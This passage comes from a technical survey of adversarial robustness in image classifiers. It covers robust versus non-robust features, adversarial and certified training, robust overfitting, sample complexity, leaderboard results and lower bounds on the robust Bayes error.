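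Changing only the training pictures raised accuracy under attack at radius 0.25 from 4 to 48 per cent. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability is partly a property of the data. But adversarial training on the original pictures gave a far more robust network, so a network trained on those pictures need not be that vulnerable. The network trained on the changed pictures was also only 22 per cent accurate at radius 0.5, so the vulnerability may have other causes too.

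The second experiment kept only the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen class, and then labeled it with that class. They limited the change to an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 pictures and 3 for ImageNet pictures. For example, they might alter a picture of a cat imperceptibly until the network classified it as a deer, and then label it a deer. Nearly every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person.

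Networks trained on these pictures still classified unmodified test pictures far better than chance. When the target class was random, accuracy was 63.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 87.9 per cent on nine groups of animal classes from ImageNet. In a stricter version, the target was always the next class in the list, so every cat was labelled a deer. A network that learned the visible content would then call ordinary cats deer and get almost everything wrong, but accuracy was still 43.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 64.4 per cent on ImageNet. The imperceptible changes must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the class of real photographs.

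### Replies to the experiments

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several comments on the paper published in the online journal *Distill*, Goh (2019) suspected that the changes might contain faint traces of robust features. He trained a linear classifier on the relabelled pictures using only features that he could prove robust. With random targets it reached 23.5 per cent on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, well above the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Some of the 63.3 per cent may therefore come from robust features. (Goh compares his result with a total of 88 per cent, which matches the ImageNet figure.) With the fixed targets his classifier reached only 6.81 per cent, so this objection does not affect the stricter version.

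Another comment, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, prompted a discussion of whether the new network merely copies the old one. There, Ilyas and colleagues answer that the experiments also work when the two networks have different architectures, so the new one cannot be copying weights. It may be copying features, but they argue that this would not produce a useful classifier unless the features were useful.

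Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. He altered pictures to fool one network while ten others, trained separately for the same task, still gave the original class. In the $\ell_2$ version, his attacks fooled the target network 99.3 per cent of the time, but only 1.7 per cent of them also fooled a newly trained network, compared with 82.5 per cent for a standard attack. When he repeated the stricter relabelling experiment, networks trained on standard adversarial examples reached 33.2 per cent accuracy on ordinary pictures, and networks trained on his reached 2.8 per cent. The weaknesses he exploited were specific to one network, so they do not come from patterns that a Bayes classifier would use.

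Nakkiran also constructed a task with black and white squares in which the best classifier is very robust, but a network that memorised wrong training labels was easy to fool. Ilyas and colleagues accepted both results. They replied that they had never claimed useful features were the only cause, and that fixing such bugs would not remove the adversarial examples that do come from useful features. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) states that the commentators could not refute the experiments and largely extended them. That is fair to the experiments, but Nakkiran's results also rule out the simple reading that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

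Nakkiran's objection to the definition matters more for the Bayes classifier. He points out that for every robust feature, there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. To construct it, one changes the robust feature's values at points that an attacker can reach but where inputs never occur. Every dataset with a useful robust feature therefore also has a useful non-robust one, even if some perfect classifier for that dataset withstands every attack.

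The cause of adversarial examples is still disputed, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes superposition as another possible cause. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons and can interfere with one another. Adversarial examples caused only by this interference would be a fault of the network, and the Bayes classifier would not have them.

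### What decides the matter for photographs

The Bayes classifier is easy to fool when its accuracy depends on features that an attacker can reverse within the permitted radius. Useful non-robust features can exist without making the classifier easy to fool. In the example with 10,000 numbers, each number is a useful feature that a change of 0.06 can reverse, but the Bayes classifier combines them all and withstands $\ell_2$ changes of almost 3. In the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, combining the weak features does not help, because the attacker can reverse all of them at once. The strong feature survives the attack but is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and only the weak features can correct those mistakes.

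Ilyas and colleagues did not determine in their experiments whether robust features alone could classify photographs as accurately as all features together. They also mention a case in which ordinary training learns a fragile rule even though a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust one exists.

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs, by 4.4 points in the table above. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can improve ordinary accuracy when training examples are few, but reduces that accuracy on the full datasets. If scarce data were the main reason for the loss, one would expect the opposite. But the loss can also come from the training method or the architecture, so it is weak evidence about the Bayes classifier.

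Comparisons between networks have the same limitation. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. By its fitted formula, the average $\ell_\infty$ distance to an adversarial example falls from 0.046 at 60 per cent accuracy to 0.016 at 80 per cent. Above 86 per cent the formula gives negative distances, so we cannot extend it to the best possible classifier.

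Richardson and Weiss repeated their comparison on real photographs. The RBF SVM was again harder to fool than the convolutional network, both on CelebA and on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, but its ordinary accuracy on the CIFAR-10 pairs was on average 7 per cent lower. They acknowledge that real data may contain the asymmetries that make the Bayes classifier fragile. Their symmetric faces cannot settle this, because Richardson and Weiss chose the spread of each class themselves. Networks trained on those faces classified real portraits only about 5 points less accurately than networks trained on real ones, so the generated faces preserve most of the information that networks use. The information they lose could still include the faint patterns that would make the Bayes classifier fragile.

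The r-separation reported for several image collections is a reason to expect that a robust and accurate classifier exists. If pictures of different classes always lie at least $2r$ apart, the balls of radius $r$ around them do not overlap, except perhaps at their edges. A classifier that gives every point in a ball the label of the picture at its centre then makes no mistakes on ordinary pictures, and no change smaller than $r$ can fool it. This classifier is a Bayes classifier, and any fragile classifier with the same ordinary accuracy would make its mistakes only at points where pictures never occur. But this guarantee depends on the true separation, which may be smaller than the one measured in a sample.

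## What adversarial and certified training reduce

Ordinary training does not find a robust and accurate classifier of photographs, if one exists. Adversarial and certified training search for one directly. With a fixed architecture, both can lower only the robust estimation error. They often also raise the ordinary estimation error, because a network closer to the robust optimum can be further from the ordinary optimum.

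### One step of adversarial training

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training replaces each example's loss with the worst loss in the ball around it. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, write the objective as

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\| \le r} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big).$$

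The attacker chooses the change $\delta$ to make the loss $\ell$ large, and training chooses the weights $\theta$ to make that worst loss small.

Nobody knows an efficient way to find the exact worst change for a deep network, so training usually relies on projected gradient descent (PGD). For $\ell_\infty$ changes, PGD starts from a random change within the ball. At each step it computes whether raising each number in the picture would raise or lower the loss, moves every number by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, and cuts the total change to each number back to the permitted range. For example, if the radius is 8/255 and a colour value has already gone up by 7/255, a further step of 2/255 would bring the change to 9/255, so PGD cuts it to 8/255. After several steps, training updates the weights using the altered picture and its original label.

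A classifier with two weights shows how this update differs from an ordinary one. It outputs class $+1$ when the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is positive. Suppose the input is $(1, 0.1)$ with label $+1$, the weights are $(1, 5)$ and the radius is 0.2. Both weights are positive, so the worst change subtracts 0.2 from both coordinates of the input, which gives $(0.8, -0.1)$ and lowers the score from 1.5 to 0.3. With the logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-ys})$ for label $y$ and score $s$, and a learning rate of 1, the adversarial update changes the weights to about $(1.34, 4.96)$, while an ordinary update changes them to about $(1.18, 5.02)$.

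Ordinary training raises the second weight, while adversarial training lowers it because the attack reverses the sign of the second number. That number still helps predict the label when nobody attacks, so reducing its weight can lower ordinary accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues' weak features are an extreme case of this.

### The two terms of TRADES

The robust risk is the ordinary risk plus the probability that a right answer becomes wrong under attack. TRADES, the method of Zhang, Yu and colleagues, has a separate term for each part:

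$$\min_\theta \sum_i \Big[\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \beta \max_{x' \in B_r(x_i)} D\big(f_\theta(x_i), f_\theta(x')\big) \Big].$$

$D$ measures how far the network's predicted probabilities at $x'$ differ from those at $x_i$. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered inputs. The second rewards stable answers, whether or not they are correct, so it is zero for a network that gives the same output everywhere. $\beta$ controls how heavily the loss penalizes instability.

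The four inputs show the effect of $\beta$ if the first term is the error rate and the second is the probability that the attacker can change the answer. The best threshold rule for ordinary inputs then has a total loss of $0.275 + 0.5\beta$, and the rule that always answers 1 has a total loss of 0.475. Training should therefore select the threshold rule when $\beta$ is below 0.4 and the constant rule, which is the robust optimum, when $\beta$ is above 0.4. Changing $\beta$ changes which network training should select, but it does not change either Bayes error or either approximation error.

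### Certified training with two neurons

PGD can miss the worst point in a ball, so adversarial training may minimise an underestimate of the worst loss, whereas certified training minimises an overestimate. The simplest version of certified training, interval bound propagation, replaces each number in the input with the range of values an attacker could give it, then computes a range for each neuron.

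Suppose the input is a single number $x$ and the network has two hidden neurons, $h_1 = \max(0, x)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x-1)$. The score is $s = h_1 - 2h_2$, and a positive score means class 1. The network therefore assigns class 1 to every input between 0 and 2. At $x = 1$ with a radius of 0.4, the attacker can reach any input from 0.6 to 1.4. Interval arithmetic gives

$$h_1 \in [0.6,\, 1.4], \qquad h_2 \in [0,\, 0.4], \qquad s \ge 0.6 - 2 \times 0.4 = -0.2.$$

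The bound is negative, so the method cannot certify the input, although the true minimum of the score is 0.6. The low value of $h_1$ occurs at $x = 0.6$ and the high value of $h_2$ at $x = 1.4$, but interval arithmetic combines them as if both could occur at once. If the label is 1, the logistic loss is 0.31 at the original input, 0.44 at the true worst point and 0.80 at the bound, and certified training minimises the loss at the bound.

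The same architecture can compute the same classes with different weights. Let $h_1 = \max(0, x-1)$, $h_2 = \max(0, 1-x)$ and $s = 1 - h_1 - h_2$. The score is again positive exactly when $x$ is between 0 and 2, but its lower bound is now $1 - 0.4 - 0.4 = 0.2$, which certifies the input. Switching to these weights raises certified accuracy and leaves the robust risk unchanged. Certified accuracy can therefore rise because the proofs become easier, without any reduction in robust estimation error.

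Certified training can also make a network misclassify some inputs in order to make a proof possible. If training could change only the weight of $-2$ in the first network, it would have to reduce the weight's magnitude to less than 1.5. The upper limit of class 1 would then move from 2 to beyond 3, and the network would misclassify the inputs between 2 and the new limit.

### A lower limit on robust estimation error

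The lowest robust risk that a deep architecture allows is unknown, but it is no higher than the robust risk of any network with that architecture. So when two networks share an architecture, the worse one's estimation error is at least the difference between their robust risks.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests published networks with AutoAttack, includes ordinarily and adversarially trained networks of the same architecture. In its table from late 2020, an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10, a common image network, classified 94.78 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and none under attack at radius 8/255. The network from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which had the same architecture but was trained adversarially with additional unlabelled pictures, classified 59.53 per cent correctly under attack. Therefore, at least 59.5 points of the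 ordinary network's 100 per cent robust risk were robust estimation error, though this bound would be slightly lower if AutoAttack missed some adversarial examples.

Much of this error remains after adversarial training. Rice and colleagues found that the robust test error falls at first and then rises, while the robust training loss keeps falling. They call this robust overfitting. The table compares the lowest robust error during training with the robust error at the end.

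| Data | Norm and radius | Lowest robust error | Final robust error | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |
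| ImageNet | $\ell_2$, 76/255 | 63.0% | 94.8% | 31.8 |

Both networks in each row come from the same training run, so the last column is a lower limit on the final network's robust estimation error. This limit may be slightly too high, because choosing the best point in training by test error favours networks that scored well by chance.

The final networks fit their training sets better than the earlier ones, so the cause is not a failure to minimise the training loss. Rice and colleagues tried smoother learning-rate schedules, larger networks, penalties on the weights and several kinds of data augmentation, but none did better than stopping early. Adding unlabelled data sometimes gave a more robust network than stopping early did, but the results varied widely from one pass over the data to the next. Wrong training labels are one suspected cause.

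Early stopping also changes the comparison between methods, and in one case it mattered more than the choice of loss. Zhang, Yu and colleagues used an early checkpoint when they reported a robust error of 43.4 per cent for TRADES on CIFAR-10, which looked like a large improvement on plain adversarial training. When Rice and colleagues repeated the experiment, the error rose from 44.1 to 50.6 per cent by the end of training, and plain adversarial training reached 43.2 per cent when they stopped it early.

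### Why robustness takes more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, constructed a problem in which one training example is enough for ordinary accuracy but not for robustness. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The input $x$ is a vector of $d$ numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean $y\theta^*$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate, where $\theta^*$ is an unknown vector of Euclidean length $\sqrt d$. From a single example $(x, y)$, the learner forms the weights $w = yx$ and classifies a new input $x'$ by the sign of $w \cdot x'$.

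Suppose $d = 10{,}000$, $\sigma = 5$, and every entry of $\theta^*$ is 1 or $-1$. The score of a new input, multiplied by its label, averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the rule misclassifies fewer than one ordinary input in 10,000. An attacker who can change each number in the input by up to $r$ can lower this score by $r$ times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum would be 10,000 for the ideal weights, but noise in the single example raises it to about 40,700. At $r = 0.25$, the attack lowers the score by about 10,200, which is more than its average, so the rule fails more than half the time.

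Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights. The attack then takes away only about 5,400, and the robust risk falls below 0.1 per cent. In general, the noise in the weights shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ examples, and Schmidt and colleagues proved that order $r^2\sqrt d$ examples are enough. They also proved that every learning algorithm has a robust risk near one half, on average over possible values of $\theta^*$, when

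$$n \le c\,\frac{r^2\sqrt d}{\log d}$$

for some constant $c$. Adversarial training cannot escape this limit, because it applies to every algorithm.

In the numerical example, the ideal weights almost always classify correctly under attack, so the robust Bayes error and the robust approximation error of linear rules are both practically zero. After one training example, nearly all the robust risk is robust estimation error, even though the ordinary estimation error is negligible. More data removes the robust estimation error, but a better loss function may not.

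The theorem gives the rate at which the required sample size grows with dimension, but not the number of photographs CIFAR-10 would need. With $d = 3{,}072$ and $r = 0.25$, $r^2\sqrt d$ is only 3.5, and photographs do not follow two spherical normal distributions.

Schmidt and colleagues trained a wide residual network adversarially on CIFAR-10. It fitted the training set completely, even under attack, but its test accuracy was 47 per cent under attack and 87 per cent on ordinary images. They also trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On all three, the networks needed more examples to reach a given test accuracy under attack than to reach it on ordinary images. On SVHN, accuracy on ordinary images levelled off well before robust accuracy did, as one would expect if the robust rule takes more data to learn.

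### Extra and generated pictures

RobustBench's 2020 table lists a WideResNet-70-16 network trained with and without extra images. At radius 8/255, the extra data raised robust accuracy from 57.14 to 65.87 per cent and ordinary accuracy from 85.29 to 91.10 per cent. The network trained without extra data therefore had at least 8.7 points of robust estimation error and 5.8 points of ordinary estimation error. This means that the loss of ordinary accuracy after adversarial training is partly due to the small sample.

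Synthetic images also help. A later copy of the leaderboard, in *Initial Query*, a test page for language models, lists a WideResNet-34-10 that reached 60.27 per cent with 10 million synthetic images. The best WideResNet-34-10 without extra data in the 2020 table reached 56.17 per cent. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) used 100 million synthetic images to bring a PreActResNet-18 to 58.50 per cent, more than the much larger WideResNet-70-16 reached without extra data.

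If the generator is trained only on the original training set, its images contain no new information about the classes. In that case, the gain shows that earlier training methods made poor use of the available examples. Schmidt and colleagues' limit would still hold, but CIFAR-10 networks had not yet reached it.

### Current records and their cost

*VanillaBench* lists the leaders among the 186 RobustBench networks it examined in July 2026. It also compares each robust network's ordinary accuracy with that of an ordinarily trained network. The last column of the table gives the average loss in ordinary accuracy across the robust networks for which the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network with exactly the same architecture was available.

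| Data and radius | Most robust network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Average loss of ordinary accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.5 |

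A figure caption in *VanillaBench* gives the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 64 per cent, but the paper's text gives it as 75.28 per cent. RobustBench's newest network dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may lack stronger ones from 2025 and 2026. Of the 30 ImageNet networks, 29 used no additional training data. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 networks used additional data, but the leaderboard does not count generated images as additional, so the true share is probably higher.

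The losses in the last column are lower bounds on the robust networks' ordinary estimation error, because an ordinary network of the same architecture classifies unaltered pictures more accurately. On average, robust training increased this part of the error by several points. The comparison is rough because many of the ordinary accuracies come from older papers with different training procedures, and some of the robust networks had more data than their ordinary counterparts. Among the 184 networks with an exact or approximate architectural counterpart, the two largest reported gains over that counterpart on ordinary inputs were 0.40 and 0.39 points.

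All four leaders use MeanSparse, which modifies a network's internal features after training, so they are not examples of retraining a fixed architecture. Among the CIFAR-10 networks built for the $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, MixedNUTS has the smallest loss against the best ordinary classifier, 4.27 points. It also changes the architecture, by combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one.

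### Two networks with the same loss

A network can have no ordinary error and still have a large robust estimation error, so minimizing an ordinary loss may not reduce the robust estimation error. In *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (2023), Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues proved that two networks with the same architecture and arbitrarily close weights can both classify all the training and validation data correctly, even though one is stable and the other is unstable.

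In one dimension, suppose all inputs of class A lie at 1 and all inputs of class B lie at 3. For some positive $b$, one rule assigns class A when $b(1-x) \ge 0$, and another does so when $b(1.5-x) \ge 0$. Both classify every unperturbed input correctly. Any increase to an input at 1, however small, changes the first rule's output, while the second rule tolerates changes of up to 0.5. Their constant terms differ by $0.5b$, which is arbitrarily small for small enough $b$. The closeness of the weights therefore depends partly on scale, since multiplying a score by a positive number never changes its sign.

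The theorem uses the same idea in $n$ dimensions. About half of the data lie at the corners of a cube, and the unstable network's output changes just outside the cube. A small random change keeps a corner inside only if every coordinate moves inwards, which has probability $2^{-n}$. In high dimensions, almost every small change alters the output, so an attacker does not need to search for one that does. With 10,000 examples, the theorem guarantees with more than 99.9 per cent probability that at least 48 per cent are unstable in this way.

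Restricting the size of the weights does not help, as the example with a tiny $b$ suggests. But the theorem concerns losses that depend only on the network's final answer, 0 or 1. The logistic loss depends on the score that the network converts into that answer. In the one-dimensional example, this loss is lower for the stable rule, whose score at 1 is positive instead of zero. The theorem therefore does not prove that the usual training losses fail to distinguish stable rules from unstable ones.

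The worst-case loss distinguishes the two networks because the unstable one fails on nearly half of the data under attack. Bastounis and colleagues accept adversarial training as a possible remedy, but note that checking every point in each ball can be overwhelming in high dimensions. They also prove that a network can be stable on all the data checked so far and still be unstable on a future input.

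### Architecture and the word "only"

Changing a network's architecture can lower robust approximation error, which retraining cannot do. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) added a module to an adversarially trained ResNet-18, which raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy against an ensemble of attacks by 4.99 points and modestly lowered its ordinary accuracy. Such a gain does not show which part of the error fell, because the module may also have made a good network easier to learn.

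Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with a fixed layer that pushes grey values towards black or white. The network then needed far fewer examples to become robust. The original architecture could already have learned such a layer, so fixing it only reduced the set of functions the network could represent. This cannot have lowered the robust approximation error, so the gain must have come from lower robust estimation error. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where few colour values are near the extremes.

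Approximation error does fall in their second mathematical model. Each of the $d$ numbers in an input is $1$ or $-1$ and matches a pattern for the input's class slightly more often than not. Suppose $d = 10{,}000$, each number matches with probability 0.6, and the attacker may change each number by up to 0.3. A linear rule that weights all the numbers equally has an average score of 2,000 for the right class, and the attack can lower it by 3,000. By Markov's inequality, every linear rule has a robust risk of at least 7 per cent here, however many training examples are available. If the classifier first replaces every number by its sign, an attack smaller than 1 has no effect, and the robust risk is practically zero. The sign step therefore removes at least 7 percentage points of robust approximation error.

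The evidence is less direct for networks trained on photographs. *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (Li and Telgarsky, 2023) cites an observation by Aleksander Madry and colleagues that small networks predict a single class for every input after adversarial training, while wider ones do better. One explanation is that the robust rule is more complicated than the ordinary one and a small network cannot represent it. In RobustBench's 2020 table, the best robust accuracy among models trained with extra data was 62.76 per cent for a WideResNet-28-10 and 65.87 per cent for a WideResNet-70-16. That gain of 3.1 points is smaller than the 8.7 points from extra data, and some of it may come from lower estimation error.

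### How large a robust network has to be

Theory suggests that robust approximation error could be substantial. According to *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024), Li and co-authors proved that the network size needed for robust classification can grow exponentially with the input dimension, even when the classes are well separated. This is a worst case over all separated distributions, so it does not establish whether classifying photographs robustly requires such a large network.

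Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke's *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) proves that, for a broad class of distributions, a model with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ noisy training examples with error below the noise level must have a Lipschitz constant of at least order $\sqrt{nd/p}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the inputs. The Lipschitz constant is the largest rate at which the output can change with the input. Keeping it near 1 while fitting the data this closely therefore takes about $nd$ parameters. For the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, that is 154 million, taking $d$ to be 3,072 and ignoring constants. A small Lipschitz constant limits how much an attacker can change the output, but a classifier can be robust without one, since its output may change steeply only in places that no attack reaches.

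Shi and colleagues obtain a smaller network by assuming more about the data. In their theorem the classes lie at least $2r$ apart, the probability of class 1 is a smooth function of the input, and it differs from one half by more than $\zeta$ everywhere. The radius $r$ must also be less than a sixth of the smallest distance between two training examples. Then there are infinitely many networks that minimise the adversarial training loss and also have a robust risk close to the optimum. They need a number of parameters of order

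$$\zeta^{-d/\alpha}\,\log(1/\zeta) + n,$$

where $\alpha$ is the number of derivatives that measures smoothness. If $\alpha$ is as large as $d$, the first term is small and the network needs only about as many parameters as there are examples. For $\zeta = 0.1$ and 3,072 dimensions, however, $\alpha = 1$ gives a first term of more than $10^{3072}$. The claim that a moderately large network is enough therefore depends on extreme smoothness, which nobody has established for photographs.

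The theorem also shows why a perfect fit to the training set can harm robustness more than ordinary accuracy. To fit a wrong label under attack, the network has to give that label throughout a ball of radius $r$. An attacker can then move any input within $2r$ of the ball's centre into the ball. Shi and colleagues prove that good solutions exist, but not that training finds them, and the rising errors in Rice and colleagues' experiments suggest that training often fails to do so.

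Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models*, put both sources of error into one bound. "Misspecified" means that the target function does not belong to the set of networks, so approximation error is present. The excess of the robust risk over its optimum is at most a generalisation term plus an approximation term. When the network grows suitably with the sample, the bound for Lipschitz losses is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

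$$n^{-\alpha/(2d+3\alpha)} + n^{-(d+3\alpha-1)/(2d+3\alpha)}\, r.$$

Both terms vanish as the sample grows, but for $\alpha = 1$ and 3,072 dimensions, halving the first takes $2^{6147}$ times as many examples. The bound for the same network's ordinary excess risk has the same first term plus a term proportional to $r$ that does not shrink with more data. Liu and colleagues take this as a theoretical demonstration that robustness can hurt accuracy. But an upper bound can show only that their analysis does not rule out a loss of accuracy. The examples in which the two optima differ are better evidence that such a loss can occur.

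### When adversarial training reaches the optimum

Li and Telgarsky proved that adversarial training can bring the robust loss arbitrarily close to the lowest value that any classifier can reach, even when labels are random. They study two-class problems and networks with one hidden layer, and train only that layer's weights. They use gradient descent on the logistic loss and stop while the weights are still close to their random starting values. They assume that the attack at every step finds the true worst point in each ball.

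One term in the bound shrinks with more training steps, another with more examples, and another with greater width, while the comparison with an ideal network accounts for approximation error. When the attacker is strong, greater width also increases the sampling term. Li and Telgarsky balance these effects by letting the width grow as $\sqrt n$ and the number of steps as $n$, where $n$ is the number of examples. With 50,000 examples, that would mean about 224 hidden neurons. As $n$ goes to infinity, the robust logistic risk almost surely converges to its optimum. The network has to widen as $n$ grows, so even in this ideal case retraining a fixed network is not enough.

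A network can have a nearly optimal robust logistic loss and still make many errors under attack. Suppose inputs at $-1$ and $+1$ are equally common, have different labels, and are each within the attacker's reach of the other. A constant answer has a robust risk of one half, the lowest possible. A network with a tiny positive score at $+1$ and a tiny negative score at $-1$ has almost the lowest possible robust logistic loss, but the attacker can always make it wrong. Moving the threshold between the classes slightly lowers the robust risk to one half, because the network then gives the same answer at both points.

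Li and Telgarsky show that, with the best threshold, the excess robust risk is at most about 1.22 times the square root of the excess robust logistic loss. For this bound to guarantee a robust risk within one percentage point of the optimum, training would have to bring the robust logistic loss within about 0.00007 of its own optimum.

Deep networks trained on photographs meet few of these conditions. PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst point, and practical training moves the weights far from their starting values. *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* leaves open whether training against a weaker attack such as PGD can give a similar guarantee, and whether the results extend to more than two classes or to the networks people use in practice.

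## The lowest error any classifier can have under attack

The robust Bayes error is the lowest robust risk that any classifier can reach for a given task and attack radius. A network that fails on 35 per cent of attacked inputs is nearly as good as possible if the robust Bayes error is 30 per cent, but could still improve by up to 35 points if it is zero. Published estimates for small photographs range from zero to about a third. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers infer the overlap between classes from a finite set of images.

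### Two bell curves

The robust Bayes error is at least as high as the ordinary Bayes error, because the attacker can leave an input unchanged. Increasing the attack radius cannot lower the robust error, because the attacker can still make every change the smaller radius allowed.

A simple example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose two classes are equally common, and their inputs are normally distributed with means $-1$ and $+1$ and a standard deviation of 1. The best ordinary classifier predicts the class from the sign of the input. It errs when an input falls more than one standard deviation from its class mean in the direction of the other class, which happens with probability 15.9 per cent.

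An attacker with radius 0.5 moves every input half a unit towards the other class. The sign rule then fails on every input from the upper class that started below 0.5 and every input from the lower class that started above $-0.5$, so its robust risk is 30.9 per cent. No other rule does better. If the attacker always makes this shift, the inputs follow two bell curves with means $-0.5$ and $+0.5$, and their Bayes error is 30.9 per cent. The error is at least as high when the attacker can adapt the shift to the classifier.

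The sign rule therefore has no estimation error, ordinary or robust, but the attacker turns a right answer into a wrong one in 15 per cent of cases, which no training method can prevent.

At radius 1 the shifted curves coincide and the robust Bayes error reaches 50 per cent. At radius 1.5 the sign rule is wrong 69.1 per cent of the time, while a classifier that always gives the same answer is still wrong half the time. *Universal Lower-Bounds on Classification Error under Adversarial Attacks and Random Corruption* warns against confusing the robust Bayes error with the robust risk of the ordinary Bayes classifier, and in this example the two differ once the radius exceeds 1.

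### Pairing inputs of opposite classes

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) gives a formula for the robust Bayes error of any two equally common classes. The formula is based on pairs of inputs, one from each class, that an attacker can move to the same point because their perturbation balls intersect. A classifier gives that point one label, so it fails on at least one input in the pair. If there are $n$ equally likely inputs and $m$ such pairs can be formed without reusing an input, every classifier has a robust risk of at least $m/n$.

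In the row of six inputs with labels 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, the attacker can move an input by one place, so inputs 2 and 4 can both reach place 3, and inputs 3 and 5 can both reach place 4. Two pairs among six inputs give a lower limit of one third, which equals the robust risk of the rule that switches in the middle. For finite problems, the largest possible set of pairs always gives the robust Bayes error itself. Bhagoji and colleagues note that their theorem is essentially a classical result about matchings in this setting.

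With continuous distributions, pairing becomes a problem of optimal transport, the study of the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. Moving probability from an input of one class to an input of the other is free if their balls meet and costs 1 per unit otherwise. The lowest total cost, $C_r$, is the share of each class that has to remain without a partner, and

$$R_r^* = \frac{1 - C_r}{2}.$$

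At radius zero, only identical inputs can be partners, so the formula gives the ordinary Bayes error. For the bell curves at radius 0.5, $C_r$ is 0.383, which again gives an error of 30.9 per cent.

Muni Pydi and Varun Jog, working on distance-based attacks in 2019, continued this approach. One can also compute $C_r$ from the classifier's side:

$$C_r = \sup_A \big[ P_1(A) - P_{-1}(A^{2r}) \big],$$

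where $P_1$ and $P_{-1}$ are the distributions of the two classes and $A^{2r}$ contains every point within $2r$ of the set $A$. Here $A$ holds the inputs of class 1 that the classifier gets right under attack. For the bell curves, let $A$ be everything above 0.5. It contains 69.1 per cent of the upper class, and everything above $-0.5$ contains 30.9 per cent of the lower class. The difference is 0.383, as before. *Universal Lower-Bounds on Classification Error under Adversarial Attacks and Random Corruption* independently proves a more general version that also covers attacks without a natural distance, such as erasing pixels.

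Bhagoji and colleagues also solved the case of bell curves in many dimensions. Suppose each number in an input has independent noise with standard deviation 1, and the class averages are $+\mu$ and $-\mu$. An attacker who can change every number by up to $r$ can shrink each entry of $\mu$ toward zero by up to $r$, and the length of the remaining vector determines the robust Bayes error. With $\mu = (2, 0.5)$ and $r = 0.5$, the remaining vector is $(1.5, 0)$, so the second number no longer helps to separate the classes and the robust Bayes error is 6.7 per cent.

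The best rule under this attack ignores the second number. Its ordinary risk is 2.3 per cent, above the ordinary Bayes error of 2.0 per cent. The ordinary Bayes classifier uses both numbers and has a robust risk of 7.3 per cent. The two optimal rules differ here because of the distribution and the attack, so more training data would not remove the difference.

The robust Bayes error can also rise sharply with a small increase in attack radius. In the earlier example with 10,000 numbers, the class averages differ by 0.06 in every number and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. The robust Bayes error is below one in a million at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.0295, 15.9 per cent at 0.0299, and 50 per cent at 0.03.

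For real images, Bhagoji and colleagues computed the best pairing using 2,000 training images from each of two classes. The classes were the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. The main experiments used $\ell_2$ changes because the classes were so well separated under $\ell_\infty$ attacks that the lower limits on error were uninteresting.

Adversarially trained networks did worse than the computed optimum, and the gap grew with the attack radius. On CIFAR-10, training did not converge beyond a radius of 1.5. The comparison used the same data for the networks and the optimum, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain the gap. The networks either could not represent the best rule for these images or did not find it.

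### More than two classes

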